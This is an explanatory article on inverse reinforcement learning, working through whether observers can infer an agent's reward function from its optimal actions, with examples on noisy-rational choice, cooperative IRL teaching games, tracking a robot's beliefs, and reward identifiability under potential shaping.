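# Can people infer an agent's reward function from its optimal actions?

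## What does it mean to infer a reward function from actions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, or a robot running one) learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer the reward it is acting for. In most of the research, the observer is a computer and the agents are people. The largest real-world application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery.

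The roles can also be reversed, with a machine acting and a person watching. Dragan (2017) observed in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that robots and the people around them have to guess each other's goals. Many cognitive scientists think people do something similar with one another, which they call inverse planning. Whether people do this well with machines is an empirical question, but it is hard to state without some formalism.

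### Reward, policy and optimal action

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is whatever about its situation matters for what happens next. It picks an action, and one step later it enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. For a robot in a maze, it might give −1 for every step before the exit. For a chess program, it might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or a probability for each action.

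What the agent tries to make large is the total, so a bad reward now can be worth accepting for good ones later. Later rewards may also count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the total is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth reward in the series counts about 39% as much as it would if it came first. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters, and at $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting.

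The optimal action in a state is the one that gives the agent the highest expected total reward, assuming it acts optimally from then on. This total is usually written $Q^*(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$, so the optimal action has the largest $Q^*$. Whether turning left is optimal depends on everything the agent could do afterwards, which makes IRL harder than inferring a preference from a single choice between tea and coffee.

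A reward function could be any table of numbers, one for each situation. Much of the work on robots uses something tidier, a weighted sum of features:

$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \cdots + w_n\phi_n$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature of the situation (is this square muddy, how fast is the car going, how far off is the next car), and each $w$ is a reward weight, the amount that the feature adds to the reward or takes from it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. It is hard to write down exactly how a good driver trades one feature against another, and easier to list the features and learn the weights from the driver. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) call a car "aggressive" if its weights favour efficiency over distance to obstacles. They add that the linear form does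 not limit generality, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes. That is true, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the features, and their model assumes that the observer already knows them.

### A delivery robot and some mud

In 1998, Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for solving this problem when the behaviour is optimal, and found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

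A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a yard. The direct route takes 4 moves and crosses one muddy square. The dry way round takes 6. Each move costs 1, there is no discounting, and the reward for delivering the parcel is the same either way, so it drops out. Call the mud penalty $m$. The direct route then totals $-(4+m)$ and the detour totals $-6$. The robot takes the detour. If that was optimal,

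$$-6 \ge -(4+m), \quad\text{so}\quad m \ge 2.$$

The next day the mud has spread sideways, and the dry way round would cost 4 extra moves. The direct route still crosses one muddy square, and this time the robot goes straight through. So $4 + m \le 8$, and $m \le 4$. Two trips have put the mud penalty somewhere between 2 moves and 4. (The example simplifies one by Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the true mud penalty is 3 moves.)

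Each bound came from comparing the robot's route with one it did not take. An observer who miscounts the muddy shortcut as 5 moves will conclude only that $m \ge 1$. An observer who never noticed the shortcut learns nothing about mud from the detour, because the detour looks like the only route. Standard IRL compares the robot's path with paths that depart from it by one action and then continue optimally. Lee and colleagues suspect that a person instead compares it with the few whole routes that come to mind. Some of the one-action departures look absurd to people, such as skirting the mud and then walking through it anyway. Machines can get the alternatives wrong too. In *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a robot misreads a person's demonstration with a cup of coffee because it is wrong about which movements that person was able to make.

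The observer also has to know the discount factor. Suppose the robot discounts at 0.9 and the mud lies on its second move. The detour's two extra moves come at the end of the trip, where they reduce the total discounted reward by only about 1.25, so the detour now shows only that $m$ is at least about 1.4. This ignores the delivery reward, which no longer cancels out because it arrives later on the longer route. The observer also needs the sensory inputs in Russell's definition, because if the robot's camera cannot tell mud from grass, a walk through the mud reveals nothing about the mud penalty.

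### Allowing for mistakes

The reasoning so far is exact inference, which rules out every reward function under which the observed behaviour is not optimal. It is brittle because a single mistake by the robot makes the observer permanently rule out the true mud penalty.

The usual repair starts with Bayes' rule. The observer gives each candidate reward function $R$ a prior probability, asks how likely the observed actions would be if $R$ were the true one, and multiplies:

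$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced a Bayesian approach to the field in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, so the output should be a probability distribution over reward functions.

Bayes' rule still needs a figure for how likely an action is under a given reward function. For this most researchers use the noisy-rational choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

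$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Every extra point of total reward multiplies an action's odds by $e^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1, and the observer returns to exact inference.

We can apply the noisy-rational model to the mud example by treating each trip as one choice between two routes. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the observer starts with three equally likely candidates, $m = 1$, $m = 3$ and $m = 5$. If $m = 3$, the detour on the first day beats the mud by one point, and the model gives it a 73% chance. If $m = 1$ the chance is 27%, and if $m = 5$ it is 95%. So after seeing the detour, the observer should put 14% on a penalty of 1, 37% on 3 and 49% on 5. On the second day the robot went straight through, which is evidence against the high penalty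 and changes the probabilities to 24%, 51% and 24%. Exact inference would have left only $m = 3$. The noisy-rational observer also favors $m = 3$ but still considers the other two possible. At $\beta = 5$ the two methods nearly agree, with the noisy-rational observer putting 99% on a penalty of 3.

The formula has several justifications, and the meaning of $\beta$ depends on which one is used. *LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to Luce's axiom in mathematical psychology, which describes how people choose among options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming that a person accepts an average reward somewhat below the best. Of all the ways of choosing that have that average, the exponential one adds the fewest further assumptions. Economists reached the same formula with models in which, as Rawat and Rust explain, the chooser never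 errs but looks erratic to the observer because the chooser knows things the observer does not. Huang and colleagues interpret the same formula as describing an observer who watches a faultless robot and cannot quite tell the best route from one that is nearly as good.

So $\beta$ can represent the agent's occasional mistakes, the observer's missing information, or the observer's inability to see small differences between routes. The last seems the most apt for a well-trained robot. If the robot occasionally makes mistakes, watching the same trip ten times helps because the mistakes average out. But if the observer can't see that one route is slightly better than another, repeated viewings don't help, and the observer needs to watch the robot in a different yard.

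*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this as the standard model of human decision-making, but proposes a lower $\beta$ wherever cognitive bias is likely to distort a judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that people depart from optimal behaviour in ways that random noise cannot capture. Both papers discuss people as the ones acting. When a person is instead observing a robot, the formula describes how they could infer its reward from its route, but whether people actually reason this way is a separate question.

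### What the observer might be trying to recover

Inferring the mud penalty meant assuming that the penalty was fixed and that the robot was acting on it. This is reasonable for a trained agent. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, is not exploring, and has a policy that does not change over time. Under these assumptions, every trip gives the observer evidence about the same reward function.

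Suppose the robot works for an owner and has not yet found out how much the owner minds muddy wheels. It acts on a belief about reward, a set of probabilities over the possible reward functions. If it gives even odds to $m = 0$ and $m = 10$, the average is 5, so it goes round the mud when that takes 2 extra moves, and also when it takes 4. A robot that is certain of $m = 5$ does the same. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, in general, given a set of probabilities over reward functions, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward function. This holds for an agent that has nothing more to learn about the reward as it acts. An observer who sees the 2-move detour and concludes that $m$ is at least 2 has therefore learned something about the average of the robot's belief. The observer can't tell from the detour how sure the robot is, and may learn nothing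 about what the owner wants.

A reinforcement learner partway through its training is different again. Its rewards come straight from the environment, as Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* puts it, but it has to estimate values, the totals that will follow, and go on re-estimating them for as long as it runs. In Q-learning, a common method, the learner keeps a guess $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and after every step moves that guess part of the way towards what it has just found:

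$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ sets how far the guess moves. These guesses can be far off even when the rewards are accurate. Suppose the mud penalty $m$ is 1, but the robot got stuck on its only trip through the mud and wasted 3 moves. It might now estimate the value of the muddy route at −8 and the dry route at −6, so it takes the dry route. An observer who assumes this detour is optimal will wrongly conclude that $m \ge 2$.

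A learner may also walk into the mud because it is exploring. Q-learning arrives at the right values only if the learner keeps trying every action, including those that look bad, and one common method is to pick an action at random a small fraction of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that unless this fraction shrinks to zero, the policy we observe is never the optimal one. Q-learning of this kind keeps a single running estimate, for each action, of the reward that will follow. These estimates aren't beliefs about reward, because the learner assigns no probabilities to possible reward functions.

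Agents can be partly trained, and an inference method that tolerates noise can still work when the agent hasn't quite finished learning. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated Q-learners whose training they had stopped reasonably close to, but short of, the optimal policy. In random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Inference is much harder when the agent has only begun to learn, like a robot on its third trip across the yard.

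### What counts as getting it right

An observer might state the delivery robot's reward weights, for example that mud is as bad as 3 moves. They might only rank the features, saying that mud is worse than an extra move. Or they might correctly predict the robot's route through a yard they have never seen, without saying anything about mud. Experiments differ in which of these they measure, and some instead have people rate how helpful or intelligent the robot seems. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed the earlier tests and found no comprehensive way to assess whether a person understands a reward function.

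Huang and colleagues judge people's grasp of a reward function mainly by how well they can predict what the agent will do. They think a passenger doesn't need to be able to write down the equation for a car's reward function, as long as they have a feel for the trade-offs the car makes. Lee and colleagues also test prediction. They tell participants what the reward function's features are, show them a robot at work, and then have them trace its best path through new scenes.

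A person can pass that test without knowing the weights. Suppose a robot has a mud penalty of 3.5 and an observer thinks it is 2.5. On a grid where the robot moves in four directions, a detour always adds an even number of moves. When a single muddy square lies across the direct route, the robot should go round under either penalty if the detour adds 2 moves, and through the mud if it adds 4 or more. The observer therefore predicts all of these choices correctly despite having the wrong weight. The error would only show in a case such as two muddy squares in a row with a detour of 6 extra moves, where the robot goes round but the observer expects it to go through.

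An observer can rank mud and moves wrongly and still predict the robot's actions. If the true penalty for mud is 1.5 and the observer thinks it is 0.5, they wrongly believe a muddy square is less bad than a move, but they correctly predict that the robot never goes out of its way to avoid one muddy square. A correct ranking, however, may not be enough to predict what the robot does. Penalties of 3 and 5 both make mud worse than a move, but the robot takes a 4-move detour around a muddy square only if the penalty is 5.

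People can also predict an agent's actions well by learning only its policy, such as "it goes round puddles", without inferring a reward function. Machine learning calls this imitation learning, and it doesn't require assuming that the agent has a goal. It works as long as new yards resemble old ones. Ramachandran and Amir argue for recovering the reward because someone who has it can make a new plan when the environment changes. A prediction test is therefore evidence about whether people inferred the reward only to the extent that its scenes are new. A study that tests people on yards much like the ones they watched may be measuring their memory for the agent's habits.

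Telling a person the weights also doesn't guarantee that they can predict what the robot will do. They still have to plan a route from the weights, and Lee and colleagues suspect that people find this hard to do from a list of numbers, especially a long one. For example, someone who has read that mud subtracts as much reward as 3 moves and a recharge adds as much as 3.5 may still not know which way the robot will turn in a yard with two patches of mud and a charger behind one of them.

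## Why would a person need to know what an agent believes about reward?

A delivery robot that thinks the penalty for driving through mud is equally likely to be 0 or 10 takes the same route as one that is certain the penalty is 5. Its owner may not care which belief it has, as long as the parcels arrive. But the difference matters if the owner has to teach the robot, because a hint about the penalty will change the first robot's belief but not the second's. In some theories of value alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), this is the owner's role.

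### A game in which only the person knows the reward

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed treating alignment as a game between a person and a robot. They saw two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person acts as if alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never stop to show where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

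A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game begins with a random draw of the starting state and of a parameter $\theta$, which fixes the reward function. In the delivery example, $\theta$ could be the mud penalty. Only the person sees $\theta$, but both players know the probabilities used in the draw. At every step, both see the current state, choose actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. The robot's policy may depend only on the states and actions so far, so the robot has to learn $\theta$ from the person's actions rather than from the rewards. Because they share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although the game doesn't explicitly require either.

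Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players always have an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state, the robot's belief about reward and, in the person's case, $\theta$. The person's best action can therefore change when the robot's belief changes, even if nothing else does, which is the formal reason for a person to want to know what the robot believes.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see and gives each of them a rule for acting before the person learns $\theta$. Because the coordinator wrote the person's rule, it can apply Bayes' theorem to each of her actions and always knows the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality", and they don't claim that people can track the belief themselves.

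### When it pays to teach

A small example shows that a person who does what is best in the moment can be making a mistake. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. If she does that with the robot watching, it will infer that $\theta$ is probably well below a half and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Including the robot's output, making two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each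 yields 51, so one of each is better when $\theta$ exceeds 41/92, and by symmetry it stays better up to 51/92. Someone acting alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half the game and the robot then moved by itself. In one grid, the path with the highest reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A teaching path visited both good spots. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that had watched teaching paths lost less reward afterwards than those that had watched highest-reward paths. The simulated teacher had to know how the robot learns, but it could plan the whole lesson beforehand. When a person and a robot act together, each turn depends on what the robot has learned so far.

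### How the person and the robot reason about each other

The optimal policies suit two perfectly rational players who have agreed on everything in advance. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for a solution that would suit a fallible person who has no prior agreement with the robot. In their solution, the person acts pedagogically, choosing her actions partly to teach the robot. The robot interprets them pragmatically, taking into account that she is teaching. Listeners interpret speech in the same way. If someone says she ate some of the biscuits, we assume she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all".

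The robot starts with a belief $b$ about $\theta$. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person sees the robot's action $a_R$ before she chooses her own, since people can usually tell from the start of a movement what a robot is about to do. Let $Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ be the total reward the pair can expect if she now does $a_H$. She chooses by the noisy-rational model:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a_H, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

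The formula differs from the usual one in that $Q$ now depends on $b$. An action is worth more to her if it will correct a robot that is on the wrong track. The robot treats these probabilities as the likelihood of her action and updates its belief:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

It then takes the action with the highest expected $Q$, averaging over its belief and over how she is likely to respond. The value $Q$ is the reward on this turn plus the discounted $Q$ expected on the next turn, when the belief will be $b'$.

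This is circular because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how likely she was to choose it under each $\theta$, which in turn depends on its value. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game, looking at each turn for action probabilities and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. There can be more than one such pair. If a person has a red button and a blue button, the robot could fetch the red object when she presses red, or it could fetch the blue one, and either convention works as long as she and the robot both follow it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but it isn't the only mathematical solution.

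In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that runs ordinary IRL fails to infer from this that she wants soup, while a pragmatic robot reasons from the same action that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. With four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooks the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person ignores what the robot is learning and the robot runs ordinary IRL. At $\beta = 1$, where the person acts nearly at random, the figures are 29% and 24%.

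Fisac and colleagues calculated these figures for a modelled person whose choices depend on the robot's exact belief. They acknowledge that a real person can't observe this belief, but assume that she "can compute it or infer it from the robot's behavior", and they treat any errors she makes as part of the noise in her choices. Apart from that noise, she has to act at every turn as if she knew the probability that the robot gives to each possible $\theta$. The noise accounts for someone who occasionally picks a worse action, but not for someone who consistently thinks the robot has understood when it hasn't and so stops teaching too early every time.

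### Simulating the robot or reading its actions

Computing the robot's belief about reward and inferring it from behaviour are different skills. To compute it, the person starts with the robot's initial belief and updates it as the robot would after everything the two of them have done. She could do this even if the robot never moved, but she has to know its initial belief and its rule for interpreting her actions. To infer the belief from behaviour, she asks which beliefs would make the robot's last action sensible. This is inverse planning applied to a belief instead of a goal, and it works only if different beliefs lead to different actions.

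Both can fail in the kitchen that *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses as its running example. A sandwich needs 2 units of bread and 1 of meat. A soup needs 1 of bread, 1 of meat and 2 of tomatoes. The robot doesn't know which one the person wants. Suppose it starts out considering them equally likely, and she adds bread.

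What the robot should now believe depends on how it thinks she chooses. If it assumes that she picks at random among the units her recipe needs, the chance of bread is 2/3 for a sandwich and 1/4 for soup, so the probability of a sandwich becomes

$$\frac{2/3}{2/3 + 1/4} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

If it expects her to teach, it will take bread as stronger evidence that she wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have reached for the tomatoes. Suppose it expects a person who wants a sandwich to choose bread with probability 0.9, and a person who wants soup to choose it with probability 0.05. (All of these probabilities are illustrative.) Then the probability that she wants a sandwich is $0.9/0.95$, or about 0.95.

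A person who tries to simulate the robot has seen everything it has seen, but she still can't choose between 0.73 and 0.95 unless she knows which assumption it makes about her. She watches what it does next, and it adds meat. Both recipes need meat, so the robot would do this with either belief, and she learns nothing from this second method. Even if it had added the second unit of bread, she would have learned only that it thinks a sandwich is more likely than soup, which is true under either belief.

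In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed for this game, the robot starts with meat. A person who wants soup then adds tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but adding any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. If she waits, the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because a person who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. In their simulations, pairs who played this way always made the right recipe, while pairs using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time. A real person would be unlikely to think of waiting unless she knew that the robot would understand what it meant.

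Malik and colleagues find the person's best action by using the robot's complete plan, including its response to everything she might do. This amounts to simulation by the algorithm rather than the person. The coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof also uses simulation. Fisac and colleagues allow either simulation or inferring the robot's beliefs from its actions. They adapted their assumption from a cognitive model of teaching between people. In that model, the teacher estimates a learner's beliefs from the learner's earlier responses, which is closer to the second method.

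### Can people keep track?

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah doubt that people can always teach this way. They point out that the teacher has to track the agent's beliefs throughout the interaction, and suggest that this "might be difficult or intractable in some settings" because of the limits of human cognition. They don't specify whether the teacher would be simulating the agent or reading its actions, and they don't test the claim. They use it to motivate having agents explain what they have learned so far, and the experiment they propose compares ways of explaining a reward function.

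In a later doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) develops the remedy by describing alignment as a two-way exchange in which the person teaches the robot and the robot gives explicit feedback on what it has learned. (Sanneman and Shah (2023) had used the same title for a conference paper that March.) Sanneman claims in the abstract that such feedback can help people teach more efficiently and effectively, which is a weaker claim than that people can't track a robot's beliefs without it.

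It is reasonable to doubt that a person can keep track of the robot's belief. With two recipes, the belief is a single number. With eight possible reward functions, it is seven numbers, and the person would have to update them all after every move while cooking. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that solving their game is generally intractable even for a computer. But a person may not need to know the whole belief. If she notices that the robot is making salad, she knows enough to stop it, whether it assigns salad a probability of 70% or 95%.

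In what they call a very preliminary pilot study, Malik and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that people teach when they work with a robot. But people can teach without tracking what the robot believes about reward, for example by making the same point as clearly as they can every time.

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues went further than Sanneman and Shah and called it unrealistic to assume that a person can directly infer the robot's belief. They model a person who estimates it by keeping 100 guesses. After each turn, she simulates the robot by applying its own update rule to every guess, then gives more weight to the guesses that make its latest action likely. The method doesn't remove the difficulty in the kitchen, because the simulated person still knows exactly how the robot interprets her, even though she is unsure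 where its belief started. The robot also interprets her actions as if her estimate were already correct.

Even with these advantages, estimating the belief took many turns. Li and colleagues started the simulated person's estimate at a random point and ran 500 turns of a cooking game at several values of $\beta$. The estimate matched the robot's belief after about 80 turns at $\beta = 10$, 140 at $\beta = 5$ and 260 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, it did not settle within the 500 turns. Few people would spend 260 turns finding out what a robot thinks they want, though real people might use shortcuts that the simulated person lacks.

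Knowing the robot's belief also didn't guarantee that the belief was right. The person's estimate of the robot's belief was most accurate at $\beta = 10$, yet the robot ended up less confident of the person's true preference than it did at $\beta = 5$. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational person is worse at teaching the robot through her actions. She can know exactly what the robot believes and still fail to correct it if none of her actions distinguish what she wants from the alternatives.

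### When the robot expects a teacher and doesn't get one

In the kitchen example, if a person picks ingredients at random and happens to add bread, there is a 27% chance that she wants soup, but a robot that expects her to teach thinks the chance is 5%. A robot can also make the opposite mistake, interpreting a careful teacher as someone picking at random and learning less than it should. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse.

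They call a person literal if she simply acts on the reward function, and a robot literal if it assumes that she does. The alternatives are a person who teaches the literal robot, and a robot that expects such a teacher. Milli and Dragan proved that the payoff the two players share always puts the four possible pairs in this order, from best to worst, though neighbours can tie:

1. a teacher with a robot that expects teaching
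2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

In the proof, each robot is by definition the best partner for one kind of person. The robot that expects teaching is best for a teacher, so a teacher does no better with a literal robot. The literal robot is best for a literal person, so a literal person does no better with a robot that expects teaching. By assumption, a teacher paired with the literal robot does at least as well as a literal person paired with it. So, for any task, a literal person paired with a robot that expects teaching does no better than a teacher paired with a literal robot.

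Milli and Dragan then tested this on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had recorded from 60 people in 2016. Each person crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, people earned money only for their own points. In the other condition, they knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would also earn money for the learner's points. The learner was another person, and the robots were programs that Milli and Dragan later ran on the recordings.

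As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But when people really were teaching, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. The theorem predicts that it should have done best in that case. It did do better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, so the prediction failed because real people differed from the model.

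Their model of a teacher is itself a version of the tracking assumption. At each step the teacher gets the ordinary reward plus a bonus for any rise in the probability that a literal robot would give to the true reward function:

$$r' = r + \kappa\,\big[\,b_{t+1}(r) - b_t(r)\,\big]$$

People making a demonstration for someone to watch later can't see how the learner responds, so they could estimate $b$ only by simulation. Of the people in the teaching condition, 70% fitted this model better than the literal one, and the other 30% behaved more like people just crossing the grid. Milli and Dragan estimate that this mixture would cut the robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, which is not enough to explain why it did worse than the literal robot. People also departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. The result shows that a robot can do badly if it relies on people to track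 a learner's belief as the model describes, but it doesn't show that people fail to track that belief.

A more accurate model of people may not help. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's actions far better, but the robot inferred the reward function no better than before. They also construct a case in which the better predictor is worse at inferring the reward function. Suppose that reward functions A and B are equally likely beforehand, and that people with A and people with B have only one action in common. In a sample of nine actions, this action is taken once by someone with A and twice by people with B. The model that predicts all nine actions best gives even odds whenever it sees this action, so the probability it gives to the right answer all three times is 1/8. A model that overestimates how often people with B take the action gives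 odds of two to one in favor of B, which raises the probability to 4/27. This error happens to compensate for another, because the robot assumed that A and B were equally common, while six of the nine actions came from people with B.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach, which might mean making them simpler. To predict what a literal robot will infer from her action, a person only has to ask what the action would mean if she weren't teaching. With a robot that expects teaching, she also has to work out how it expects a teacher to act. Milli and Dragan didn't test whether people find literal robots easier to teach.

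## Do optimal actions contain enough information to fix the reward?

The difficulties so far have mostly come from human limitations, such as overlooking a route or losing track of a robot's belief. Suppose instead that the observer knows the yard and the discount factor, and has unlimited time and computing power to watch a trained robot act optimally and analyze what it does. The reward is identifiable if she can then single out one reward function. She can't do this from a single environment, so the important questions are which reward functions remain possible and whether they lead her to different predictions.

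### One policy, many reward functions

A policy $\pi$ is optimal if the agent could never gain by departing from it for one action and then returning to it. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The condition is

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Each side of the inequality is a weighted sum of rewards, so an observer who knows the policy has a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which turns every inequality into $0 \ge 0$. If a robot gets no reward on any route, all routes are equally good, so whichever one it takes is optimal.

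Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal actions unchanged, since it scales both sides of each inequality equally. A robot that loses 1 point per move and 3 for mud behaves like one that loses 10 and 30.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out a less obvious candidate reward function. If the robot has a single best action in each state, the observer can assign a positive reward to that action and zero to all the others. The robot would then turn left at the gate because it is rewarded for turning left there. This reward function fits everything she has seen, but it doesn't assign rewards to actions at a gate in another yard.

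Ng and Russell handled this surplus of reward functions by choosing the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This is a tie-breaking rule, and nothing in the robot's behaviour shows that the true reward function has that property. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action that the robot never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take. This rules out the zero function, unless the robot takes every available action.

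### Potential shaping

People who train reinforcement learners often add extra rewards to guide them towards a goal, and they want to do this without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of addition that is always safe. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For each step from $s$ to $s'$, add the discounted potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one:

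$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, suppose a robot can go from a gate to a door in one move, or in three moves by way of a path and a bridge. Each move gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. Let the potentials be 5 at the gate, 9 on the path, 7 on the bridge and 0 at the door.

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to door | −1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −6 |
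| Gate to path | −1 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 3 |
| Path to bridge | −1 | 7 − 9 = −2 | −3 |
| Bridge to door | −1 | 0 − 7 = −7 | −8 |

The direct route's total falls from −1 to −6, and the long route's falls from −3 to −8. The additions on the long route (4, −2 and −7) sum to −5, the same as on the direct route, because the potentials of the path and the bridge are each added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potentials at the two ends. The direct route is still better by 2 points, although the robot would now earn 3 points for stepping onto a path it never takes.

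With discounting, the additions over $n$ steps sum to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the trip ends in a state whose potential is zero, or never ends, every course of action from $s_0$ loses $\Phi(s_0)$. The values of all actions in a state therefore fall by the same amount, and the differences between them don't change. An observer can choose the potential of each square in the yard separately, and each set of choices gives her another reward function that fits the same optimal actions.

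Bonuses that don't come from potentials are riskier. If the robot got 3 extra points whenever it stepped onto the path, it could step on and off forever and gain a net point each time. Bonuses that come from potentials can't cause this, because they cancel around a loop. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that didn't come from potentials.

### What different observations leave open

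Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions an observer could still not tell apart after unlimited observation of various kinds. The main cases are these:

| What the observer has in unlimited supply | What she still can't determine |
|---|---|
| The choice probabilities of a noisy-rational agent whose $\beta$ she knows | The potentials, and how reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action |
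| The full policy of an optimal agent | The potentials, the division among chance outcomes, the scale, and how much worse the inferior actions are |
| Trips made by an optimal agent | All that the full policy leaves open, and most of the reward in places the agent never visits |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for steps that can't happen |

Many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour because it shows only which actions are best. The observer can choose any value for each state, set the rewards so that the best actions achieve it, and make the other actions worse by any amount. If she sees only the robot's trips, she learns even less. A robot that never goes near the pond might lose 2 points there or 2,000. The only restriction is that going to the pond must not be better than what the robot does.

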